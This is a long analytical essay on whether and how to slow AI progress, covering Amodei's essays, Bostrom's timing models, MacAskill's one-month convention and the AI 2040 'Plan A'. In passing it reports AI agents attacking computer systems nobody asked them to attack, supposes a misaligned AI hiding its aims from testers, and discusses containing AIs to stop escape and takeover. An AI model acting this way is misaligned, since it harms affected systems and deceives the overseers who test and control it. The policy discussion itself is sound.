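The moral argument is that somebody who dies the year before a cure arrives gains nothing from it, and no later generation can make that up to them. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. For anyone who judges outcomes by the interests of people who already exist, a long delay is therefore a very large loss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to weigh that loss against the risks in calculations published in 2026.

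The best reply comes from Amodei's later *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He still expects that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, but he wants companies to improve its capabilities more slowly. His reasons are that AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the company Hugging Face. He thinks spending an extra year or two on safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A short delay would postpone the cures, but a large enough catastrophe would prevent them, so even someone who cares only about people alive today could accept the delay if it reduced the risk enough.

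In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposes laws that would limit how fast AI may improve itself. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If he is right about the time needed, many more people would die while they waited, so the argument from medicine is much stronger against his proposal than against Amodei's.

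None of this is a reason to hurry permanent decisions such as dividing up space. But a society that accelerated medicine and postponed the philosophy would still make some philosophical choices, because some of the promised treatments would affect its long-run goals. Amodei hopes for "biological freedom", meaning full control over weight, appearance and reproduction, and for treatments that improve ordinary people's everyday experience. If most people used them, the treatments would change the bodies, lifespans and perhaps the temperaments of the people who later deliberated about those goals.

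### Learning goals by acting

Popper's piecemeal engineering and Kelly's protopianism are positive accounts of how societies improve, though MacAskill considers them too limited for what is coming. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper urged reformers to fight the worst existing evils instead of building an ideal society. People who disagree about the ideal can often agree that an epidemic should end. A reformer who changes one institution can also compare the result with what she expected, and undo the change if the result is bad. A planner who changes everything at once can't tell which change caused which result, and may have to silence critics for decades while carrying out the plan.

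Kevin Kelly's "protopia" is a process with no final state. New technology creates nearly as many problems as it solves, but the small surplus makes each year slightly better than the last, and these gains accumulate. On this view, people discover many of their goals along the way. For example, few people in 1950 could have said anything useful about what they wanted from the internet.

The mathematician John von Neumann came to a similar view in a 1955 essay, which *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes. He thought useful and harmful techniques were too closely related to separate, and the only safeguard he could find was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He also thought most first guesses about the effects of new technology were wrong. If so, a debate held before the technology existed would mostly be about effects that never happened.

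Trial and error only works if people survive the errors. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group with ordinary education and resources do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but he thinks research under present institutions will probably find some eventually, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner. He can't prove this, and he admits that people's views on it depend heavily on the field they trained in. But if such recipes exist, piecemeal engineering fails for them, because people might not survive the first mistake.

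Popper's piecemeal engineering is a good argument for acting before all the goals are settled, but a much weaker one for acting faster than the results arrive, because learning takes time. Suppose a type of drug has a side effect that takes five years to appear. If companies launch ten such drugs a year, patients will be taking 50 of them before doctors notice the problem. If companies launch a hundred a year, patients will be taking 500, and society will have committed itself ten times as heavily to the same experiment before the first result comes in.

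The underlying difficulty is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after the British scholar David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody yet knows what effects it will have. By the time they know, the technology is hard to change because people have built their lives and businesses around it. In 1900, for example, a government could have altered the future of the car with a few rules, but it had no way to foresee the suburbs and motorways that governments today can't easily move.

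Both sides can use the Collingridge dilemma. Supporters of acceleration argue that rules written before anyone has seen a technology are guesses, so it is better to build, watch and correct. Those who would wait reply that if correction later becomes nearly impossible, people should take much more care before they start. Collingridge himself concluded that societies should favour technologies and decisions that they can correct easily, which only partly supports each side.

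People need to learn about a technology's effects before it becomes entrenched. Amodei's change of mind shows how this can work for AI. He thinks proposals to pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their risks, in his view, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he argues, researchers could learn a great deal from existing models. If he is right, three years of development taught people something that earlier debate could not have. But his own industry also became larger and harder to restrain in those years.

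### The power to enforce a halt

The economist Robin Hanson made the most thorough version of the objection from enforcement in 2021, arguing against the long reflection. He starts from the premise that most large social changes come from many small, local choices that happen to point in the same direction, not from any single project or decision. Within a few decades, these choices add up to changes so broad and deep that reversing them would be extremely hard, even if it were possible in principle. Irreversible change of this kind is therefore very common.

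This makes irreversible change much harder to halt than it sounds. To prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, governments need to stop a few exceptional and fairly localised events, but to prevent ordinary irreversible change for centuries, somebody would have to control the countless small choices that produce it worldwide. Ord hopes for the bare minimum of binding international rules. Hanson replies that control on this scale would amount to a world government, whatever it was called.

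Hanson also argues that a society that allowed only the changes needed for philosophical discussion would itself be enormously changed. People would get used to a static world of debate, and many would come to see it as right or even ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, any small group that liked things as they were could block it, and the reflection could continue forever. He accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think about especially important actions, but he objects to a general halt.

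Stocker argues that halting for 10,000 years of reflection would require some 500 generations to give up gains, such as those from new technologies, for the benefit of descendants further from them than the builders of the pyramids are from people today. He quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who protested after the failed revolutions of 1848 against treating the living as pillars that hold up a floor for others to dance on.

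Stocker also argues that the arrangement would undermine itself. If the first group to explore the galaxy would gain more than it would lose by interrupting the reflection, every group has a reason to defect. Each group also knows that the others have this reason, so none expects the reflection to last, and there is even less to gain by keeping to it. He thinks only authoritarian institutions could hold everyone back. Much longer lives might help, since people would be more patient if they expected to live to see the reflection end. But whether to extend life that far is one of the questions the reflection was supposed to answer.

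Stocker considers whether a computer could do the reflecting very quickly. One estimate puts all the computation in all the human brains that have ever lived at about 10³⁶ operations. A planet-sized computer could perform about 10⁴² a second, enough to repeat all human thought in a millionth of a second. If computation on that scale could answer moral questions, nobody would need to wait 10,000 years. Stocker argues that people would still have to build the machine first, and could make disastrous permanent choices while building it.

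The long reflection might also turn into stagnation. Without economic growth, people can become better off only at someone else's expense, and they may start to use moral arguments mainly to get a larger share. A static society would also lose some useful checks on its thinking. Engineers find out they are wrong when a bridge falls down, and companies find out when customers leave, but philosophers may never find out, so ideas could spread because they were pleasant or fashionable. These concerns are plausible, but there is little evidence for them because no society has ever tried to stop growing in order to think.

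Ord would let most ordinary progress continue, so the worry about stagnation doesn't apply directly to his version of the long reflection. But ordinary progress produces the irreversible changes Hanson describes. A defender of the long reflection seems to have to either allow these changes, which would keep settling the future while people deliberate, or prevent them, which requires a powerful authority.

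The most promising reply is to distinguish change that is hard to reverse from change that removes the ability to choose. A country that builds its cities around cars has made a choice that is hard to reverse, but its citizens can still vote, move house and build railways. A regime enforced by machines that always obey it would take away its citizens' ability to choose. If a period of reflection needs to prevent only the second kind of change, most of Hanson's small choices can go on as usual. A few rules can be enough, such as bans on sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System or permanently transferring military command to AI. These rules would be much easier to enforce than rules about everyday life because they cover large, visible projects.

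Better rules for ending the halt would help with the veto. If a ban lapsed automatically unless two thirds of countries voted to renew it, a small minority could no longer keep it going forever. But just over a third of countries could then end it too early, and one of them might already be prepared to launch. A narrow ban also becomes harder to enforce as technology improves, because inspectors can watch a handful of launch sites but not every small group that might one day build a probe. These versions answer much of Hanson's criticism for a halt of a few decades, but less of it for the thousands of years that some supporters of the long reflection have in mind.

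### Whether better AI should come before the debate

The fourth argument is that a debate about long-run goals should go better after acceleration than now if AI can make people healthier, better informed and better at finding agreement. Amodei suggests that AI could collect opinions from large numbers of citizens and look for common ground, work alongside judges to make decisions more consistent, and watch for violations of basic rights by courts or the police. He also expects gains in mental health, wellbeing and education to strengthen democracy, because all three are associated with lower support for authoritarian leaders.

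On this view, a society that settled its goals today, before accelerating technology, would rely on its present knowledge and institutions, including their prejudices. MacAskill's own case for moral uncertainty is a reason not to trust the results.

But improving a technology does not determine who will use it. Amodei expects AI to favour health, but he sees no strong reason to think it will favour democracy and peace in the same way, since it can help both sides in a conflict. He thinks it will probably improve propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats need most. He also does not think that wealth reliably helps, pointing out that American policymakers expected trade to make China more liberal as it grew richer, and it did not.

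Whoever controls the most capable systems could therefore make the important decisions before anybody asks for the advice. Amodei's own plan illustrates the problem, though he intends it as protection against something worse. He wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI, use it for "robust military superiority", and share the benefits with countries that support the coalition. He hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies remain dominant. Many people would prefer that to a world run by dictators, but it would still settle which countries set the terms, perhaps for good, before the better-informed debate had started.

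The argument is strongest if the tools for deliberation arrive early, and if people outside the leading companies and governments can use them and have enough power to act on the results. Rapid progress doesn't guarantee any of these conditions, and political institutions may be too slow to bring them about. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June 2026 essay, compares these institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a full day to say hello. By September, Amodei was arguing that a slower pace would give society more time for the public deliberation it needed.

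### What governments and companies have said

Official arguments for acceleration tend to mix human benefit with national rivalry. In January 2025, Executive Order 14179 committed the United States to "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Not all of these benefits depend on the United States being ahead. A military advantage exists only if a rival lacks it, but a cure for cancer would help American patients just as much if a Chinese laboratory found it.

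President Trump used both kinds of argument in September 2026, after several heads of AI companies had called for a slower pace. He argued from growth when he promised never to "stifle" a technology that he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). In a November post that RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) reproduced, he likewise appealed to states that "want to become RICH". "Super intelligence" here is the administration's new name for AI in general, which replaced the older term under an order Trump signed in September, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

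Trump's other arguments were about China. He said the race would have a winner and a loser and no "second place", and asked why he should agree to anything with China while the United States was leading. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and calling the companies' warnings "a hoax".

The argument from benefit counts against any slowdown, even one that every country joined, because patients everywhere would wait longer for treatments. The argument from rivalry applies only if one country slows down alone. A joint slowdown that preserved the American lead would leave the United States no worse off relative to its rivals, though reaching and verifying such an agreement is a separate problem. Trump's claim to be "leading by a lot" also weakens his case for urgency, since a country with a large lead can slow down somewhat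 and stay ahead. A government that accepted the whole argument from rivalry would still need to settle its long-run goals, because it would have to decide what to do after winning.

The administration allows some oversight of AI companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President Vance prefers working with the companies to regulating them, and the accord they signed in September is voluntary. The companies have since promised to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026). The Cabinet is also less united than the president's remarks suggest. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, describes "fiercely divided" factions that a new federal task force will have to reconcile.

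Companies disagree with each other too. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have played down fears of runaway AI and stressed that each company is responsible for the safety of its own products, according to Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote that a company that finds its unreleased models frightening can slow down without anyone's permission. He suspected that Amodei wanted rules that would hold back newer competitors.

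This objection to a coordinated slowdown would apply even if the benefits of AI were modest and China were far behind. It is convincing for dangers that a company can contain by holding back its own product, but less so for dangers that depend on what the whole industry does, because a cautious company can't protect the public from a system that a competitor releases.

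## Middle courses: a short convention, a slower pace, and tools for deliberation first

An industry-wide slowdown doesn't have to last for centuries. William MacAskill has proposed pausing AI for one month while governments write rules for the intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project, where Eli Lifland works, has proposed slowing AI research for about a decade. Others would leave the overall pace alone and try to make protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. All of them want more time or better tools before people make irreversible decisions, but none expects societies to agree on long-run goals first.

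### A one-month convention

MacAskill described his convention in a short note that Forethought published in January 2026. He calls it work in progress and doesn't currently plan to take it further. It would work like this:

1. Experts define a threshold that marks the start of the intelligence explosion. AI benchmarks, investment figures and macroeconomic indicators serve as guidelines, but a panel of leading experts makes the final decision about whether AI has crossed it.
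2. The United States commits in advance to pause frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems, for one month from that point.
3. During the month, it holds a convention. Other countries may send delegates if they verifiably pause too and don't do anything aggressive, such as stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model).
4. The convention drafts treaties on matters that have little or no regulation.

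The treaties would cover further AI development, new weapons, space resources, the rights of digital minds, who may have superintelligence, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. They would also cover less obvious subjects, such as the deuterium in the oceans, which fusion power could make valuable, and energy use, since limiting it could slow AI without regulating it directly.

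The panel would start the delay, which would end after a set time unless the convention decided to continue. The United States would probably still make the final decision on the treaties. MacAskill compares this to the founding of the United Nations, when Americans wrote almost all of the charter. He is open to giving other countries more power, but thinks that would make the plan much less feasible.

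He would wait for the threshold because a month is most useful just before events speed up. By then, AI could help the delegates think, people would have a better idea of what was coming, and more political leaders would take it seriously. A threshold also turns a gradual process into an event that politicians and campaigners can prepare for. But the pause has to start before AI might take over, and before one country is so far ahead that the others can no longer put pressure on it, for instance by refusing to supply essential equipment. Nick Bostrom has similarly advised reaching AGI quickly and pausing before deployment.

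A moment that meets all these conditions may be hard to find. An AI that is good at working out treaties will probably be good at AI research too, so the most useful help might arrive after the explosion has begun. The panel would also have to judge ambiguous evidence, such as Anthropic's report that Claude leads 26% of its AI research. One reader of the note worried that the threshold might never arrive, and that governments would neglect the dangers of gradual progress while waiting for it.

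MacAskill's plan works best if AI speeds up over several months or a few years, which is what he expects. If the speedup took only days or weeks, the delegates might arrive after the important events were over. He thinks this is very unlikely, and suggests that countries could agree beforehand to pause as soon as the panel declares that the threshold has been reached. If AI speeds up more slowly, ordinary politics could probably cope, but the convention would do little harm.

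The plan also needs the leading country to be well over a month ahead, because a rival that refuses to pause could catch up. MacAskill argues that the United States would benefit from the pause because other countries would have less reason to steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack before it became too powerful. Its leaders might also worry about their own positions, because nobody can predict who will be in charge after an intelligence explosion.

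It is harder to see what would make the agreements last. Soon after the convention, the United States might be so powerful that nobody could hold it to a treaty. MacAskill replies that it might keep its word anyway, or that the treaties could include a means of enforcement, such as requiring an international project to carry out all further AI development. Such a rule would help because it would change who has the power. But the United States would have to give up its lead, and a one-month pause was attractive because it avoided that.

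A month is very short for writing treaties. MacAskill cites as successes the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, which took about nine months to negotiate, and the agreement that created the World Trade Organization, which took more than seven years. Even the San Francisco conference on the UN Charter, which started from a draft, lasted two months. His best answer, which would make the month mainly a deadline, is that people usually do most of the work on a new constitution before the convention meets, and that a planned convention would give think tanks a reason to start early.

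A month would be too short to settle long-run goals, however well prepared the convention was. Delegates could still temporarily ban claims on space resources, or extend the convention if they needed longer. MacAskill says the most compelling alternative is to regulate each issue as soon as possible. That would lose the benefit of better AI advice and clearer evidence, but it wouldn't depend on anyone recognising the right moment.

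### Plan A: ten years instead of one month

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a much longer proposal by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. It tells a year-by-year story in which the world is on course for superintelligence in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Larsen and his colleagues call this "Plan A" because they recommend it, not because they predict it. They put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo.

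The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the stages in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

- **Late 2020s.** The United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly. They put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both sides can inspect.
- **Early 2030s.** Companies keep training better models, but only up to a limit on capability. Both countries raise the limit by the same amount at the same time.
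- **Mid-2030s.** Development pauses when AI reaches the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these systems work on alignment, and on most other problems, inside data centres designed to stop them escaping.
- **Around 2040.** Once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments hand them final control over matters such as nuclear weapons. Humans continue to make ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows.

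Each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator, and the two governments would negotiate the shared limit. Other countries would get access to AI and a share of the wealth in exchange for following the rules, but would have little say. The dates are flexible, and Rodriguez and Cox explain that the pause may continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment.

#### What the ten years are for

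Most of the time is for making AI safe. Kokotajlo gives several reasons a few months wouldn't be enough. A misaligned AI could hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so developers can't simply test for the problem and fix it. AI designs may also change several times on the way to superintelligence, and each change could mean stopping or starting over. Safety measures also take time. He doubts human researchers alone could finish in ten years, but thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers working at 100 times human speed might finish in a few.

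This is why Plan A lets AI improve before the pause. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the length of a slowdown is a poor measure of its value. A long pause before researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would have taught them little about those models. A slowdown helps more if capable AI does much of the safety research and if developers can use safer but less efficient designs. For example, governments could ban models that reason in a form people can't read, and companies could use more computing power to make up for the lost efficiency.

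*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a 95% chance of a great future if Plan A runs for ten years as described, 50% for a cruder ten-year slowdown that only limits computing power, and 20% for no slowdown. These are the author's personal judgements. The piece also cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or getting significantly worse within ten years. If every such failure left the world no better off than having no slowdown, the chance of a great future under Plan A would be about 57% (half of 95% plus half of 20%). That may be too low, since a damaged agreement could still do some good. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even with Plan A.

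The slowdown would also give other companies and countries time to catch up, so that no small group controls all the most powerful AI. Companies would publish nearly everything about how they train their models, which would make catching up easier.

People would use some of the time to work out what values to give AI, a process Alexander describes as something between research and debate. He expects it to end with each country choosing its own values or leaving the choice to companies and individuals. AI systems would then bargain over any conflicts. This is much less ambitious than the long reflection because people wouldn't have to agree on a goal. However, those who controlled no AI would have little to bargain with.

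#### A slowdown with very fast growth

Kokotajlo and his colleagues think their slow future would be faster than the one most supporters of acceleration expect, which is an unusual answer to people who worry about lost benefits. In their scenario, the economy is growing about 85% a year by 2032–33, and countries then limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs, but a "citizens' dividend" more than covers everyone's material needs. Alexander describes the choice as one between cancer cures in 2035 and an uncontrolled superintelligence in 2033. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers".

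They also have reasons not to go slower. The agreement might collapse, as arms control treaties often have. A secret project could eventually build something dangerous with a small number of hidden chips, and better technology would make such projects easier. Alexander adds that other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would build up while people waited for safer AI.

The promise of fast growth depends on AI being as powerful as the authors expect. If AI would otherwise bring only moderate improvements, Plan A could delay some of them without preventing a catastrophe. Alexander accepts that his argument would then be wrong.

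Fast growth also makes Plan A's ten years less useful for deliberation than they seem, because the plan delays superintelligence but not most of the upheaval that makes careful debate difficult. An economy that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade. People would be trying to decide what they want while nearly all of them lost their jobs, and Kokotajlo expects existing political factions to disappear and new ideologies to replace old ones. He thinks AI advisers would help people keep up, but admits that people would still think at their normal speed.

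#### What happens if the agreement collapses

The most detailed criticism is about the computing power that would build up during the slowdown. Plan A favours improving AI by adding chips over inventing better algorithms, because it is easier to guard a data centre than to stop an idea from leaking. But if the agreement collapsed, everybody would resume racing with far more chips than before. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood.

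The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion goes about five times as fast for each tenfold increase in computing power. In its scenario, computing power grows roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The table shows how much this growth would shorten an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| Year the agreement collapses | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time it takes |
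|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 5² = 25 times | about 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 5⁴ = 625 times | about 14 hours |

Plan A acknowledges the problem and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, close to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If either side broke the agreement, both sets of data centres would be destroyed, and each country would be left with a smaller reserve of chips that reflected the balance of power before the deal.

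Forethought doubts that leaders would go through with it. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects the other to strike back. Here, a country could hold back from punishing a cheat for fear of losing its own data centres, chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* concedes that, without good preparation, a collapse could leave the world in more danger than if nobody had slowed down.

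Forethought would instead start by having countries stop building chip factories and data centres, so that AI improved slowly through better software. The drawbacks are that algorithms leak and that developers would sooner need designs that are harder to understand. But countries could switch to Plan A's approach later by building more data centres, while switching in the other direction would mean destroying valuable ones. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but leans towards software because that choice is easier to reverse. This argument seems right but incomplete, because a leaked algorithm can't be taken back.

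#### Who would decide, and whether they would agree

Critics also say that Plan A doesn't explain how countries would decide what to allow. In a discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, someone from the Plan A side replied by inviting people to suggest something better and arguing that openness and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation, even if countries had to settle everything else case by case. That may be true of safety, where the two governments share a strong interest. It is less reassuring where they want different things, such as on how much freedom citizens should have in a world full of AI.

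*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* rejects the opposite complaint, that the goal is a central planner. It says the deal creates no such authority, and it doesn't regard nationalising AI companies as the best response.

*Total research transparency would be nice*, by an employee of the AI testing organisation METR, points out that publishing all this research would wipe out companies' extremely valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead over China. Forethought worries that China would be in a stronger position to win a race if the agreement failed, and that a Chinese victory could end in a worldwide dictatorship. It still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would raise the risk of such a dictatorship.

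Many people don't believe either government would agree. Zvi Mowshowitz puts this objection near the top of his list of common criticisms in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, along with complaints that the plan is too fast or far too slow. Kokotajlo answered in Axios' *First look* that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to people who probably won't listen.

### Changing the order of technologies

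Governments might not need to agree on an overall pace if they could change which technologies come first. Bostrom called this differential technological development in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He argued that people should speed up beneficial technologies, especially those that protect against other technologies, and hold back dangerous ones. In biology, for instance, that means promoting vaccines, sensors and protective equipment while delaying new biological weapons for as long as possible.

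The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the pace. Suppose a dangerous technology is three years away and the defence against it is four years away.

| What people do | Danger arrives after | Defence arrives after | Time without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 years | 4 years | 1 year |
| Slow all research to half speed | 6 years | 8 years | 2 years |
| Bring the defence forward by 18 months | 3 years | 2½ years | none |

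Slowing everything down doubles the time people face the danger without a defence, because it delays the defence too. The extra three years before the danger arrives could still help if people used them to prepare in other ways, such as by passing laws. But funding only the defence removes the undefended period without delaying anything else.

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt applied this idea to AI in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), which Forethought published. They want to bring forward AI applications that help people understand what is happening, coordinate with each other and deal with particular risks. Forethought (2026) followed with design sketches for such tools, including some for collective epistemics (how groups work out what is true) and strategic awareness. It also argued that international AI projects should promote differential AI development. A joint project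 would have an advantage over separate funders because its members could decide together to improve AI's forecasting or negotiating skills before improving its ability to build new AI.

This approach delays dangerous capabilities only relative to the protections against them, so each delay can end once the relevant protection works. Funders, companies and governments make the choices separately, and nobody sets an overall date. That makes the approach much easier to start than Plan A, because a foundation can pay for a forecasting tool without China's agreement. But it can't prevent a company from building a dangerous technology before the protection is ready.

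A stricter version, set out in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, adds a ban on systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. The ban would last until developers could build more powerful systems with strong guarantees of safety. Developers could still build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of these features or keeps people firmly in control, such as a system that is superhuman at one scientific task. *Engineering the future* accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". It argues that almost everyone would still benefit in the end, but that leaves out people who die during the wait.

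#### How one tool would work

One of the tools that Keep The Future Human suggests would check where a claim comes from. If MacAskill's expert panel had one when it considered Anthropic's 26% figure, it could trace the number from a news story to the company's own report, then to the task records behind it. Digital signatures could show whether anyone had changed the records since Anthropic made them. The panel would also learn that Claude had rated the tasks, and could ask human experts to rate a sample again. If their ratings were much lower, the panel might decide that the threshold was still some way off.

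That would help with one important decision but wouldn't settle it. A signature can show that nobody has altered a record, but the record may have been inaccurate when it was signed. The panel would still have to decide how much automated research counts as the start of an intelligence explosion.

The same tool could do a lot of damage if misused. If it can trace a claim to its source, it can also help a company find the employee who leaked a safety report, or help a dictatorship find the first person to share a banned story. A government could also use it to make propaganda more convincing by certifying only the records that supported its position. Developers could reduce these dangers by letting sources prove that a document is genuine without giving their names, and by having several independent organisations run the system. These protections would need to be in place when the tool is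 released, because a government already using it to find critics would have little reason to add them.

Good tools would also make the other proposals more realistic. MacAskill's delegates need AI advice they can trust within a month. Plan A relies on AI forecasters to persuade voters and politicians to make sensible decisions, and Alexander presents these forecasters as the answer to doubts about political will. Researchers have begun testing whether AI can help people deliberate, but helping a small group agree is much easier than persuading a government to give up an advantage.

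### How each would divide up space

MacAskill's delegates would have a month to deal with space resources, along with everything else on the list. They could probably agree to a temporary ban on claiming other star systems, which would leave the question open. They might also be tempted to divide those systems permanently while everyone was gathered. The United States would run the process, so a permanent division would probably reflect American preferences and that month's balance of power.

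Plan A leaves most of the question until superintelligence can advise on it. According to a comment on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the plan's supplement on space says that advanced AI might need to think seriously even to define torture and slavery precisely enough to ban them everywhere. But Plan A does suggest ways to share out resources in space. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* criticises a version in which everybody gets a claim and may sell it. Rich people could then buy up other people's galaxies, and the distribution of wealth when AGI arrived would permanently affect who owned the universe. The critic compares this to Russia in the 1990s, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade.

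The critic would ban the sale of claims, or leave most resources for later generations to allocate. Plan A considers a similar scheme, in which people distribute 10% of the resources immediately, another 10% after a century and another 10% after a millennium, leaving 70% still unallocated. This is a good way to allow for moral uncertainty, provided the people who receive the first 10% don't become powerful enough to take the rest.

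Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) builds on a suggestion in Plan A's supplement that every probe leaving the Solar System carry a superintelligent guard. The guard would stop settlers from seizing other people's star systems, and in Forethought's version it would also stop them from causing suffering on a vast scale. Forethought admits this would be a form of lock-in, and wants people to think carefully about the rules before any probes leave. Even a plan to let every settlement choose its own way of life would therefore need some agreement on goals first.

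Some people would change the order of technologies, developing ways to detect launches, check compliance with treaties and negotiate a fair division before anyone could build a fast interstellar probe. This would improve the eventual decision, whoever made it. But this approach includes no rule against launching early, and holding back only the probes would be hard because the robots and rockets needed for them have many other uses.

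A temporary ban adopted by MacAskill's convention could cover that gap while people built the tools and argued about the division. The ban would have to last much longer than the convention, until about 2040 under Plan A's timeline.

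## What a delay costs and what it buys

Proposals for delay range from one month to thousands of years or more. Choosing between them requires comparing what people would lose by waiting with what they would gain. The result depends mostly on whose interests count. A person-affecting view counts only people who already exist, while an impersonal view counts everyone who may ever live, including people whose existence depends on the choice.

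The philosopher Elliott Thornley explains the appeal of person-affecting views with the example of a couple who decide not to have a child who would have been happy. If nothing else changes, their decision leaves no existing person worse off. But such views also imply that human extinction is no worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time. The impersonal view avoids that conclusion, though it can require large sacrifices from existing people to make extinction slightly less likely.

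### The gamble for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch superintelligence if only existing people count. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die immediately in a risky operation but will eventually die of the disease without it. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play is safe.

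His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. He assumes that people have about 40 years left on average. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would develop medicine that gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

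(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%, so someone who only wanted to maximise their expected years of life would accept a chance of human extinction of up to about 97%.

The 97% figure depends on the assumption that people would live extremely long lives. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The model also gives the thousandth year of a person's life the same weight as the coming year, and it leaves out the option of launching later, when AI might be safer.

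### How long to wait for safer AI

Waiting gives safety researchers more time, but some people will die before the launch. A simplified version of Bostrom's timing model shows how to weigh the added safety time against these deaths. It assumes that people will live so long after a successful launch that the years before it hardly matter.

Let *m* be a person's yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes, *p* the chance that a launch would kill everyone, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces *p*. A person who waits another year has a chance *m* of dying first, and loses a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − *p*. The expected loss is *m*(1 − *p*). The gain is the fall in risk, *rp*. Waiting is worthwhile until the two are equal:

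*rp* = *m*(1 − *p*), so *p* = *m*/(*m* + *r*)

With 40 years of life left, *m* is 1/40, or 0.025. The table shows the results if AI risk starts at 50%.

| Rate at which AI risk falls (*r*) | Launch when risk reaches | Wait | Chance of living to see a successful launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20% | about 9 years | 64% |
| 0.50 | about 5% | about 5 years | 85% |
| 0.01 | 71% | none | 50% |

In the last row, the risk is already low enough that people should launch. Waiting ten years would reduce it only from 50% to about 45%, and a person would have a 22% chance of dying in the meantime. The wait is also short when safety progress is very fast, because researchers soon finish most of the work. Waits are longest when the starting risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

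Bostrom's full model includes several other considerations. The table below lists some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* if AI risk falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
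| Future years count 3% less for each year of delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

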